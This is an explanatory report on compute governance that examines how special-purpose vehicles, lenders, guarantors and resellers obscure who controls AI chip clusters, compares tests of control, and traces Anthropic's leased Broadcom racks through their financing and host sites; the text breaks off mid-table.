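# Opaque financing of AI computing power and what it means for oversight

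## Why oversight through computing power depends on knowing who controls it

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that runs it. "Compute" means computing power and, by extension, the chips that supply it. AI companies train and run their most capable models on clusters, which are large groups of AI chips networked to work on one job. A government that knows where the big clusters are and whose models run on them can tell who is building powerful AI, and knows where to intervene if it wants the work to stop.

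Many proposals for overseeing AI through computing power date from a time when the large cloud companies mostly bought their own chips and ran them in their own data centers. Since 2025, much of the new hardware has reached AI developers through more complicated arrangements. A company set up for the purpose buys the chips, a fund lends it the money, a supplier guarantees the payments, and the firm that rents the machines may rent them on to somebody else. An official who finds the owner's name in a register may therefore know very little about who is using the cluster. How much this matters depends on why the official needs the name.

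### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out what is still the standard argument for overseeing AI through computing power. The argument starts from a difference between chips and digital files. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies once they spread. A chip is a physical object, and two customers cannot use the same capacity at once.

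Large clusters are also hard to hide. The 2024 paper's example was an Amazon system of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) put a new training campus at around 200 megawatts, as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use. Officials can make a fair estimate of what a stock of hardware could train by counting the chips and looking up their rated speed. Few firms make these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

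The remaining property, excludability, is the one the new financing strains. Whoever possesses a chip controls the network connection through which users send it work and can, as a last resort, unplug it. Sastry and colleagues had a simple two-party arrangement in mind, in which a person who wants to use AI chips either possesses them or rents them from a cloud provider that does.

They recognized that most AI development already ran on rented chips, so the location and ownership of a cluster "can only tell a regulator so much" about its use. They proposed that cloud providers check who their customers are and report large jobs. The proposal is sensible, but it still assumes that only two parties are involved. It works if a single provider controls the cluster and the customer it checks is the company whose model runs there.

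Later writers have mostly kept this view of cloud providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), on civilian control of military AI, repeats it and adds that the overseer needs evidence that neither comes from nor passes through the people operating the system. Loan documents and leases might sometimes qualify, because lenders and landlords also hold copies.

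### What regulators want it for

Governments and researchers have at least five jobs in mind for compute, and they do not all need the same name.

A training-compute threshold imposes extra duties on a model or its developer once training has used more than a set number of operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26. Such a rule depends on somebody being able to add up the whole training run and attribute it to one developer. If two cloud companies each supply half of a 10^26 run, each records only 5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody can verify or enforce a threshold without seeing how the compute is used, and that software for telling training apart from other work becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. So a regulator has to recognize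 that two customer accounts, perhaps in the names of different companies, belong to the same developer.

The 2023 order also required reports from companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large cluster. It is clear who must report when one firm does all three, but when a financing company acquires the chips, a contractor builds the cluster and a landlord houses it, all three may have to report, or each may assume that another will.

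Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI. Export controls like this work best when the buyer is also the user, but customers can rent chips and use them remotely without ever importing them. Researchers proposed customer-identification rules for cloud providers to close that gap. The version in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* goes beyond a name and card number to cover beneficial ownership (who ultimately owns or benefits from the customer), key personnel and the stated purpose.

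Emergency shutdown is the use of this oversight that depends most on knowing who controls the computing power. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI work on demand. They believe the default course of AI development is highly likely to end in catastrophe, but argue that even people who doubt this should want the capacity to stop. An official ordering a halt needs to reach whoever has operational control, the practical power to decide which jobs run and to stop them. A fund with a claim on the machines would be little help in an emergency, and a company that exists only to hold a lease may have no engineers.

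Investigators who arrive after an incident start with something a model did, identify the model, and ask the compute provider who deployed it. Sastry and colleagues compare this to contacting the host of an illegal website whose owner is anonymous. The method relies on complete records linking the machine to the customer, and each firm that rents and resells capacity adds another point where those records could be missing.

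Verifying an international agreement on AI involves two tasks that require cooperation from different people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Ownership hardly matters for this task, because the inspectors need only someone who can let them in. Checking that the chips are not training a forbidden model is harder. The data center would keep a registry of what its chips had done, inspectors would verify the entries (by re-running some of the work, for instance), and the operator would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a violation. The operator would need full records and the authority to share them. Scher and Thiergart also warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one model together,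 so inspectors would want to know which sites the same company controls.

### The parties behind one cluster

Seven roles can now stand where Sastry and colleagues had a provider and a customer.

| Role | What it contributes | Its hold on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Sells the chips; may also invest in customers or guarantee their payments | Decides who gets future deliveries |
| Equipment owner | Holds legal title to the chips | Can reclaim them under the terms of the lease |
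| Lender | Supplies most of the purchase money | Has a claim on the chips or the rent if payments stop |
| Building owner | Provides the site, power and cooling | Controls physical access and electricity |
| Operator | Runs the machines from day to day | Can start, stop and measure jobs |
| Reseller | Rents capacity and rents it on | Knows the next customer and can cut it off |
| Developer | Trains or runs its model there | Chooses the work |

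One company can fill several of these roles. When Google trains a model on chips it designed, in a data center it owns and runs, its name fills nearly every row of the table. At the other extreme, each row names a different firm, some of them in different countries, and a regulator who asks for "the owner" could get several different answers, all of them true.

### The financing in plain words

Suppose an AI developer wants $5 billion of chips without paying for them up front. Investors create a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for this one transaction. They put in $500 million, and the SPV borrows the other $4.5 billion and buys the chips. The SPV (the lessor) then leases them to the developer (the lessee) for five years. The rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan. If the rent stops, the lenders can seize the chips, but usually not anything else the investors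 own.

Lenders may still doubt that a young AI company will be paying rent in year four of a lease. To reassure them, a third party, often a supplier with a stronger balance sheet, can provide a backstop, which is a promise to cover the payments or the losses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes such an arrangement for chips leased to Anthropic, in which support from the chip company Broadcom lowered the interest rate on most of the debt.

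This can be a form of off-balance-sheet borrowing. Had the developer borrowed the $5 billion itself, the debt would appear in its main accounts, visible to every investor. A lease can keep some or all of the obligation out of those accounts. In one method Van Nieuwerburgh describes, the tenant signs a series of short leases and adds a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the property sells for less than an agreed minimum. The lender gets nearly the security of a long lease, while under US accounting rules the tenant records neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a liability at the outset. He cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the hyperscalers, the handful of very large cloud and internet companies, have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets. Such commitments are not necessarily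 secret, since Moody's was able to add them up.

### Why the change is recent

For years the big cloud companies paid for their data centers largely out of profits, which meant, as Van Nieuwerburgh explains, that the firm that owned the machines also decided what ran on them. Then the machines became too expensive to fund this way. By his figures, a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, which generate much of the demand, have no public credit rating and could not raise such sums alone, so they have relied on the credit of larger firms.

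Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, documented the turn to debt in *Financing the AI boom*. They found that the leading firms' free cash flow had fallen behind their capital spending. Private credit funds negotiate loans directly with borrowers and hold them until they mature. Their outstanding loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, rising from under 1 percent to nearly 8 percent of all private credit lending. These figures include "big data" and cloud-technology firms, so they overstate the money going into AI clusters, but the upward trend is clear enough.

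In March 2026 BIS staff named the new arrangements "shadow borrowing". According to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a dedicated vehicle usually buys or develops the data-center assets. A group of sponsors puts in equity, and the vehicle borrows the rest privately from credit funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or a commitment to buy capacity, and may add guarantees. The hyperscaler's rent services the debt. In economic terms, it replaces one very large purchase with years of operating expenses, and most of the debt stays off its books.

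The hyperscaler's minority stake complicates oversight. An overseer who searched for the vehicle's majority owner would find the other sponsors, who may never run a job on the machines. Searching for the tenant instead would identify the hyperscaler.

Not all AI hardware is held in structures like this. Ordinary corporate bonds remain the hyperscalers' main source of outside money, with more than $100 billion issued in 2025, and a company that sells bonds to buy chips still owns the chips. But the shadow part of the financing is growing, and by the summer BIS was describing it more bluntly. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) describes chip makers and hyperscalers taking stakes in AI developers and in neoclouds (newer cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips). The developers and neoclouds then commit to buying chips or computing power for years. The paper also describes data centers leased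 back to hyperscalers under contracts with exit clauses. The terms are "typically poorly disclosed", and borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once.

### Whether complicated finance hides control

BIS is worried about who loses money if demand for AI disappoints. AI Now Institute's *Require Full-Deal Transparency* raises a similar concern. It argues that SPVs mask the financial health of big technology firms, and that federal policymakers should either forbid public companies to hide data-center investments in them or investigate the deals fully. Neither concern is about who trains which model. A financing structure can obscure investors' losses even when everyone in the industry knows whose computing jobs run in the data center.

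There are good reasons to think that the company controlling the computing power can often be identified even when the financing is opaque. Much of the outside money pays for buildings and power, while the hyperscalers have largely bought the computing equipment with their own funds, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out. A cloud company that keeps its own chips in a rented building controls them much as it would in a building it owned. Lenders also need to know who the tenant is, because they rely on the tenant's credit. Meta's Hyperion data center belongs to a web of SPVs that Van Nieuwerburgh calls opaque, yet he identifies Meta as the only tenant.

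Yu (2026), in *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, takes the stronger view that financing contracts determine who really controls computing capacity. This is more plausible when the financing vehicle holds the chips as well as the building, because the owner and lenders then have rights over the machines too. Van Nieuwerburgh describes this practice as just beginning. Exit clauses also matter, because a tenant identified this year may be gone after the next renewal date. The tenant may also be a neocloud whose own customers do not appear in any of the financing documents.

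Five special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) with one named tenant at the end may give a regulator less trouble than a single rental contract with a reseller that doesn't disclose its customers, so the number of companies in a chain is not enough to show that control is hidden. Anyone who claims that a particular cluster has a hidden controller therefore has to identify the contract or missing record that hides it, and anyone who claims that a rule would reveal the controller has to show that the rule would cover that contract or require that record.

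## Deciding which kind of control matters

Lawyers, accountants, lenders and engineers define control differently. The industry analyst Bajarin (2026) notes in *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets* that asking who owns or finances a rack of AI hardware, who uses its computing power, and where the capacity sits increasingly produces "three different answers for the same rack". An official therefore has to choose a test of control before trying to identify who has it. Six tests cover the main possibilities.

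### One cluster, six answers

Imagine a cluster of 20,000 chips that costs $1 billion. A special-purpose vehicle, LeaseCo, buys it with $950 million from a bank and $50 million from a fund, then leases it for five years to a neocloud. The neocloud rents all the capacity to an AI developer. Everyone expects the chips to sell for $300 million when the lease ends. If they sell for less, the neocloud pays the first $50 million of the shortfall and the chip supplier pays the next $200 million. If they sell for more, the supplier takes 80 percent of the surplus and the neocloud takes the rest.

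| Company | Part in the cluster | Test that names it |
|---|---|---|
| LeaseCo | Bought the chips | Legal title |
| ChipCo | Supplier that covers most of any fall in the chips' value | Economic ownership |
| CloudCo | Neocloud that leases and maintains the cluster and will resell the chips | US accounting test |
| FundCo | Owns all of LeaseCo's shares | Corporate control, starting from LeaseCo |
| ParentCo | Owns 60 percent of LabCo | Corporate control, starting from LabCo |
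| BankCo | Lender that can veto large customers and take over the lease after a default | Contractual control |
| LabCo | Developer that chooses every job | Operational control |

### Legal title

The legal owner of the chips is whoever holds title to them. Courts look at title when two parties claim the same equipment, and lenders check it before accepting equipment as collateral. Here LeaseCo holds title, and it may have no employees.

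Legal title is useful for counting hardware because each machine has only one owner. Bajarin describes a cluster that a neocloud owns, a hyperscaler rents and an AI developer uses. The manufacturer reports a sale, the neocloud an asset, the hyperscaler a lease commitment and the developer a multi-gigawatt pipeline. Adding up these four reports would count the same hardware four times.

A register of legal title works badly for finding developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the register would show almost nothing for either company. Even a database of "owners" may not follow legal title. Epoch AI's own database attributes ownership informally. It credits some chips held through joint ventures or SPVs to the technology company behind them, but credits rented capacity to the cloud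 company that provides it.

### Economic ownership

The economic owner gains when the chips rise in value and loses when they fall. Investors, credit analysts and financial supervisors use this test.

Suppose LeaseCo's chips sell for $100 million, $200 million less than expected. CloudCo pays $50 million of the difference and ChipCo pays $150 million. If the chips sell for $400 million, ChipCo collects $80 million of the surplus and CloudCo collects $20 million. ChipCo is the main economic owner in both cases, but it may be unable to log in to any of the machines, and an official would learn very little from it about what the cluster was training.

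### The US accounting test

Accountants have to decide which company, if any, must consolidate a vehicle, which means including the vehicle's assets and debts in the company's own accounts. Normally the majority shareholder consolidates, but that rule doesn't work for a variable interest entity (VIE), whose shareholders have too little money at risk, or too little say, for their votes to determine who consolidates it.

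The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the US rules. Under FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), a company must consolidate a VIE if it has both of the following:

- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Each company with an interest in the vehicle applies the test to itself, and the one that passes is the "primary beneficiary". A 2015 FASB update confirmed that the primary beneficiary could be a lender or guarantor as well as a shareholder.

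One of FASB's worked examples closely resembles an AI lease. An entity raises $950 of debt and $50 of equity, buys property and leases it out for five years. The lessee guarantees much of the property's resale value and can buy it at a fixed price. It also maintains the property and handles any sale. FASB concludes that the lessee is the primary beneficiary, even though the investors supplied all the money.

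In another FASB example, a guarantor covers every credit loss on a pool of mortgages. FASB names the guarantor only because the guarantor also sets the rules for handling the loans and can replace the company that collects the payments. ChipCo has no comparable powers. CloudCo maintains the chips, will resell them and bears the first $50 million of any shortfall, so an accountant would probably name CloudCo.

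It is also possible that no company meets the test. FASB describes two drinks companies that own a joint venture equally and need each other's consent for every important decision. Neither has power over the venture alone, so neither consolidates it. Two AI companies could own a cluster through a joint venture on the same terms and train a model there every day without either being the venture's primary beneficiary.

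### Corporate control

The test for corporate control traces shares and votes from a company up to its parents. Stock exchanges and export-control agencies use versions of this test. The result depends on which company you start with, since LeaseCo's shares lead to FundCo and LabCo's lead to ParentCo.

FundCo may have little decision-making power despite its 100 percent stake. In FASB's lease example, the entity cannot buy or sell assets during the five years under its governing documents. FASB explains that when shareholders put in too little money to finance an entity, whoever provides the rest is unlikely to let the shareholders make decisions against that funder's interests.

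ParentCo matters more, especially for export controls. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed foreign parties to companies in which they own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Two listed parties holding 30 and 25 percent of a company would bring it under the rule. The agency suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027.

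While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, these restrictions apply only to the listed party and entities that are not legally distinct from it, such as branches. If ParentCo were on the list, the rule, when in force, would cover LabCo because of ParentCo's 60 percent stake. During the suspension, a separately incorporated LabCo would not be subject to the list-based restrictions, though other export controls might still apply.

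Votes, board seats and profits can also belong to different people. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes one share, held by the founders' company, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. A trust elects the majority of the board. Strategic business partners hold most of a class of shares that has economic rights but almost no votes. An official who worked out who controls Anthropic might still not know who could switch off the chips it rents.

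### Contractual control

Contracts can give a company the right to end a lease, approve users, reclaim capacity or take over after a default ("step in"). Lenders and landlords negotiate these rights, and competition authorities study them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers gave the cloud companies some consultation, control and exclusivity rights.

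In the invented cluster, BankCo can refuse any customer that wants more than half the capacity and take over the lease if CloudCo stops paying. A government might use BankCo's veto to keep an unacceptable customer out, but not to stop a job already running.

SpaceX's rental of computing capacity to Anthropic shows how slow exit rights can be. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side could end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. The companies later amended the terms, and according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), neither side can now give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. If an emergency arose in December 2026, the ordinary exit right would free no chips for about four months.

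Elon Musk has also written on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release contained no such clause. Officials should not rely on this claimed right until someone produces the contract language.

### Operational control

Engineers and incident responders look first for operational control, the power to choose which jobs run and to stop them. Different companies can hold these powers. LabCo's engineers choose the jobs and can cancel them, but CloudCo's technicians can also disconnect the network or cut the electricity, even if LabCo objects.

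The company that operates a building may therefore not be the one running AI models in it. Epoch AI points out that Microsoft obtains some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. An inspector at one of those sites might meet the neocloud's staff and learn that their customer is Microsoft, but still not know which of Microsoft's customers is running a model there.

The test also misses influence from above. LabCo's engineers might control every job and take their instructions from ParentCo.

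### Matching the test to the purpose

| Purpose | Party the official needs | Test to use | In the invented cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | The developer that runs the whole job | Operational control over the choice of jobs | LabCo |
| Export control | The end user and its parent | Operational control, then corporate control | LabCo and ParentCo |
| Emergency shutdown | Whoever can cut power or access immediately | Operational control over stopping jobs | CloudCo and LabCo |
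| Incident investigation | Whoever can link a machine to a customer and a model | Contractual links, then operational control | CloudCo, then LabCo |
| Counting chips under an agreement | Whoever can account for the chips and admit inspectors | Legal title, plus physical access | LeaseCo and CloudCo |
| Checking what the chips computed | Whoever holds the job records and may share them | Operational control, plus contractual rights to the data | LabCo and CloudCo |
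| Financial stability | Whoever bears the losses | Economic ownership and the accounting test | ChipCo and CloudCo |

A developer can split a training run between providers, so the developer, LabCo, must be responsible for adding up the total computing power that counts toward a threshold, rather than the provider, CloudCo.

A shutdown order should go to CloudCo as well as LabCo. LabCo can save its work and stop cleanly, but CloudCo can act if LabCo refuses or if an intruder has taken over LabCo's accounts. The order can go out before anyone knows who owns LeaseCo.

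### When a cloud company runs a developer's model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models. A customer might send a question to Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud, where Amazon's chips produce the answer. Anthropic earns revenue from those chips. But Epoch AI explains that a developer in this position may lack operational control of the chips, and so be unable to switch them to its own research.

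AI companies can record similar sales differently, so accounting does not settle who the computing power belongs to. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 through a cloud company. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI has counted only the portion it keeps from some partner sales. Semafor reported that this portion was 20 cents of each dollar until this year.

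The difference depends on which company is the "principal", the one responsible for delivering the product to the customer. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Microsoft's cloud. Both follow US accounting rules, according to The Decoder. Yet in each case a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own chips for its own customers.

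Epoch AI follows each developer's revenue accounting when it estimates the developer's computing power. It therefore includes hosted capacity for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, a choice that can change the estimates by 10 to 25 percent. At the high end, Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models might need a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI's own fleet, which Epoch put at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (a unit that converts mixed chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed). Including that hosting could add up to about 435,000 H100-equivalents to OpenAI's total.

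Hosted sales may account for a larger share of Anthropic's computing power than Epoch estimated. Epoch started from a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025. It assumed that the partners kept 20 to 40 percent of each sale, which implied hosted sales of roughly $1 billion and about 10 percent of Anthropic's computing power. Reuters later obtained a confidential version of Anthropic's filing. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports that sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion, or 47 percent of revenue, and that the two companies kept only about 16 cents per dollar. If computing power rises in line with sales, the hosted share would be closer to 20 percent than to 10.

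Revenue is a poor guide to control. OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026 and, according to Epoch, no longer receives any share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts its models. A test based on that revenue would miss OpenAI's connection to the Microsoft machines running its models.

A regulator should record hosted capacity separately, under the names of the cloud company and the developer. It should not count this capacity as available for the developer's next training run, because only the cloud company can redirect the chips. If a hosted model proves dangerous, an order to stop serving it has to reach every cloud company that hosts it. Investigators would need the cloud company's customer records and the developer's knowledge of the model.

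### Using a finance test for a safety question

A company that does not consolidate a data-center vehicle in its accounts may still control the data center in ways that matter for safety. Non-consolidation means only that the company lacks power over the vehicle's most important economic activities, or lacks a significant share of its gains and losses. The typical error is for an official to treat this accounting result, which was worked out for investors, as evidence that the company does not control the data center. Meta's accounting for its Hyperion data center could easily lead officials to make this mistake.

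LabCo lacks both. It pays for the capacity it uses and has no stake in what the chips sell for, so it would not consolidate LeaseCo. But it chooses every job that runs on the 20,000 chips.

An official could also make the opposite mistake and treat ChipCo as the controller because it could lose $200 million. ChipCo might have some influence over CloudCo, because CloudCo will want more chips one day. But an emergency order sent to ChipCo would waste time while the job continued.

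Financial records are still worth reading, because leases identify tenants and guarantees identify suppliers. Regulators could also borrow parts of FASB's method, which ignores contract terms that have no substantive effect and counts power that a company holds but has never used. A safety version would be based on power over what the cluster computes, instead of power over the activities that most affect its economic performance. It would drop the requirement of financial exposure, since a company can train a dangerous model on machines in which it has no stake. If two companies must both consent to every job, both would be responsible, whereas neither would be in control under FASB's test.

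## Tracing a leased cluster through its holding companies

An official who knows which kind of control matters still has to identify who holds each role. In a leased cluster, contracts are a better guide than shareholdings because each contract links one party to another. The equipment lease shows who owns the chips and who rents them, the loan shows who lent to the owner, and a guarantee shows who has promised to cover missed payments. An official who traces only the equipment owner's shares will often reach an investment fund and get no further.

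### The order of work

1. Find the company that holds title to the chips, which is the lessor in the equipment lease. Get its registered name, because the press often uses the name of the deal or of the fund behind it.
2. Find that company's lenders. Note how much they have lent, what they can seize, and which of them get paid first.
3. Find the owner of each building that houses the chips. It is often a separate company with lenders of its own.
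4. Find the tenants. One company may rent the chips while another rents the building.
5. Find the guarantors, and note what each one receives if it has to pay. Some guarantors only lose money, while others can take over the lease and with it the cluster.
6. Find the developer that chooses the jobs. This may be the tenant of the chips, or a customer several contracts further on.

An investigator tracing a cluster identifies the tenant before the guarantor, because a guarantee covers a particular tenant's payments. The developer running jobs on the cluster comes last. Lenders care more about the rent than about those jobs, so the financing documents may not name the developer. Each name needs a date, because machines arrive in batches and leases are transferred.

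### Who owns Anthropic's racks

In 2026 Anthropic arranged to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs (tensor processing units), Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps design. Tracing the deal is a useful exercise because many companies are involved and Broadcom's two main public accounts of it each leave something out.

Broadcom (2026) disclosed in the notes to a quarterly report that on June 8 it arranged for an "investor partner" to take on agreements to buy AI racks (cabinets of chips), along with the related leases to "a customer". It named neither party but said it had guaranteed the customer's rent. A day later, in a joint press release with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, Broadcom (2026) named Anthropic and put the deal at $35 billion, but did not mention the guarantee. An investigator has to match the two documents by date and subject to learn both who the parties are and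 who guarantees the rent.

Epoch AI identifies the owner of the racks as AI XPV Platform, an SPV that borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The press release, however, uses "AI XPV Platform" for a financing program meant to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity to several AI developers, including OpenAI. Epoch AI also labels one of its charts "AI Hardware XPV". A program can't own racks or answer a court order, so an official would want the company's registered name before going further. If later deals under the program use new SPVs, an official would have to trace each one separately.

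The answer also depends on the date. The investor partner took over existing agreements, so an official checking in May would have found a different company on the lessor's side, probably Broadcom itself.

There may be a further lease. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that took effect on March 31. Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of cash rent on leased equipment. The tenant is an Anthropic subsidiary, so a search for the parent company's name alone could miss the lease.

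This lease and the one AI XPV now holds are probably separate and cover different chips. AI XPV has to pay its own lenders in cash, and rent that reaches Broadcom as a promise to pay later wouldn't help it do that unless Broadcom put in the money. An official who mistook two leases for one would undercount Anthropic's hardware, while the opposite mistake would mean counting the same racks twice. The equipment schedules attached to each lease would show whether they cover the same chips.

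### Who lent the money

Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and a group of global banks. According to Epoch AI, they committed $34.5 billion, which the press release rounds up to $35 billion. The debt is split into three tranches, or layers, with different claims on the same rent and racks.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
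| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

The lenders release this money as racks arrive, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. In August, Epoch AI expected around $24 billion to have been released by summer 2027. Broadcom has since reported that the deployment is under way, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings* (2026). The headline figure of more than a gigawatt therefore describes the finished deal. To find out how much computing power Anthropic has under the lease on a given day, an official needs to know which stage the deliveries have reached.

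The racks are the lenders' collateral, so the lenders have good reason to know that the machines exist and where they are. The published terms give them no say in which models Anthropic trains.

### Where the racks stand

Broadcom and its partners said the racks would go to "Fluidstack-based sites". Fluidstack is a cloud company that develops and runs data centers. Epoch AI identified five projects in which Fluidstack will rent space for Anthropic. Together, the projects have about $15.2 billion of debt and 1.43 gigawatts of critical IT capacity, the power available to the computing equipment itself.

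| Project | Sponsor | Critical IT capacity | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

At each of the five sites, a dedicated project company borrows the construction money, owns the finished building and collects the rent, but doesn't own the TPUs. Tracing the racks led to one vehicle and one group of lenders, but the owners and lenders of the buildings have to be traced separately for each site.

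Matching racks to buildings is harder than the list of sites suggests. The chip deal covers "more than 1 gigawatt" and the buildings can supply 1.43 gigawatts. The difference could be rounding, spare capacity, or room for chips from another purchase. Anthropic uses four families of chips, and Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that a building leased today can take whichever chips arrive when it is finished. An inspector at Barber Lake should not assume that every rack in the hall belongs to AI XPV.

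### Who rents what

Anthropic rents the racks from AI XPV, and Fluidstack rents the buildings from the project companies. Fluidstack supplies the space to Anthropic, which also pays Fluidstack for deployment and operating services. At Abernathy and Meridian Arc, Fluidstack is both the tenant and a partner in the venture that owns the site.

According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's filing for its share sale describes an approach called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that another company operates for it. Anthropic lists Fluidstack USA I Inc. as one of the companies for developing and running data centers. This name is more useful than "Fluidstack" because it identifies a particular company that an official can write to.

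These contracts lead to Anthropic as the developer, and the trace can stop there. Anthropic's engineers choose which computing jobs to run. Fluidstack's staff run the facilities, so they can presumably cut off the machines if Anthropic won't. A shutdown order should therefore go to both companies.

The arrangement could still fall outside a customer-identification rule written for ordinary cloud services. Such a rule normally requires the company that rents out computing capacity to identify its customers. Here Anthropic gets its machines from AI XPV, a financing vehicle, and its space and staff from Fluidstack. AI XPV could say that it is a leasing company, and Fluidstack could say that it hosts equipment its customer already has. This hardly matters here, because Anthropic is publicly known to be the customer. With a lesser-known tenant, an official might find that no company had a duty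 to identify it.

A lease is also weak evidence that anyone is using a cluster yet. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases begin between 2026 and 2028. Until a lease starts, Anthropic's name on it shows that the company expects to control the capacity.

### Who stands behind the rent

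B lenders were willing to lend $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent interest, backed only by Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the racks. A2 lenders accepted 5.75 percent, partly because Broadcom had promised to cover their losses. On $24 billion, the gap of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders.

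Broadcom's exposure under its promise grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. Broadcom puts the maximum at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of debt the promise supports, perhaps because Anthropic will have paid down part of the early borrowing before the last racks arrive.

Google is the guarantor for the buildings. It protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent, on terms that vary by project. At Lake Mariner, the project Epoch AI describes most fully, Google's support for each lease begins only when that lease begins. Until a building is ready, the lenders depend on TeraWulf's commitment to finish it. An official who looked up the guarantor during construction could therefore get a different answer from one who looked a year later. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its support.

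Interest rates can provide a clue when a guarantor or tenant is hard to find. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the loans of the neocloud CoreWeave and found that the cheapest had an effective rate of 7 percent. That loan is backed by CoreWeave's contract with Meta, and apart from some standard exceptions, the lenders can't seek repayment from CoreWeave itself. The loans that CoreWeave guarantees cost 9 to 15 percent, although the most expensive dates from 2023, when lenders had less experience with this kind of debt. A rate that looks too low for the borrower is a reason to search the contracts for a financially stronger company, but it doesn't identify that company or show whether it uses the machines.

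### How control can move after a default

While everyone pays, the guarantors have no role in running the cluster. If a tenant stops paying, a guarantor may acquire one.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when AI XPV owes $20 billion on A1 and A2 and $3 billion on B. Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the racks sell for $12 billion, all of it goes to the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom owes them the other $8 billion, and the B lenders get nothing from the sale. If the racks sell for $21 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders are repaid in full, the B lenders get $1 billion of their $3 billion, and Broadcom pays nothing. Broadcom therefore has a strong incentive to get the racks to somebody who will pay well for them.

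The building lease has its own rules. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and assume the lease, or it can fund a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt. The possible results, for any AI XPV racks at that site, look like this:

| Event | The racks | The building |
|---|---|---|
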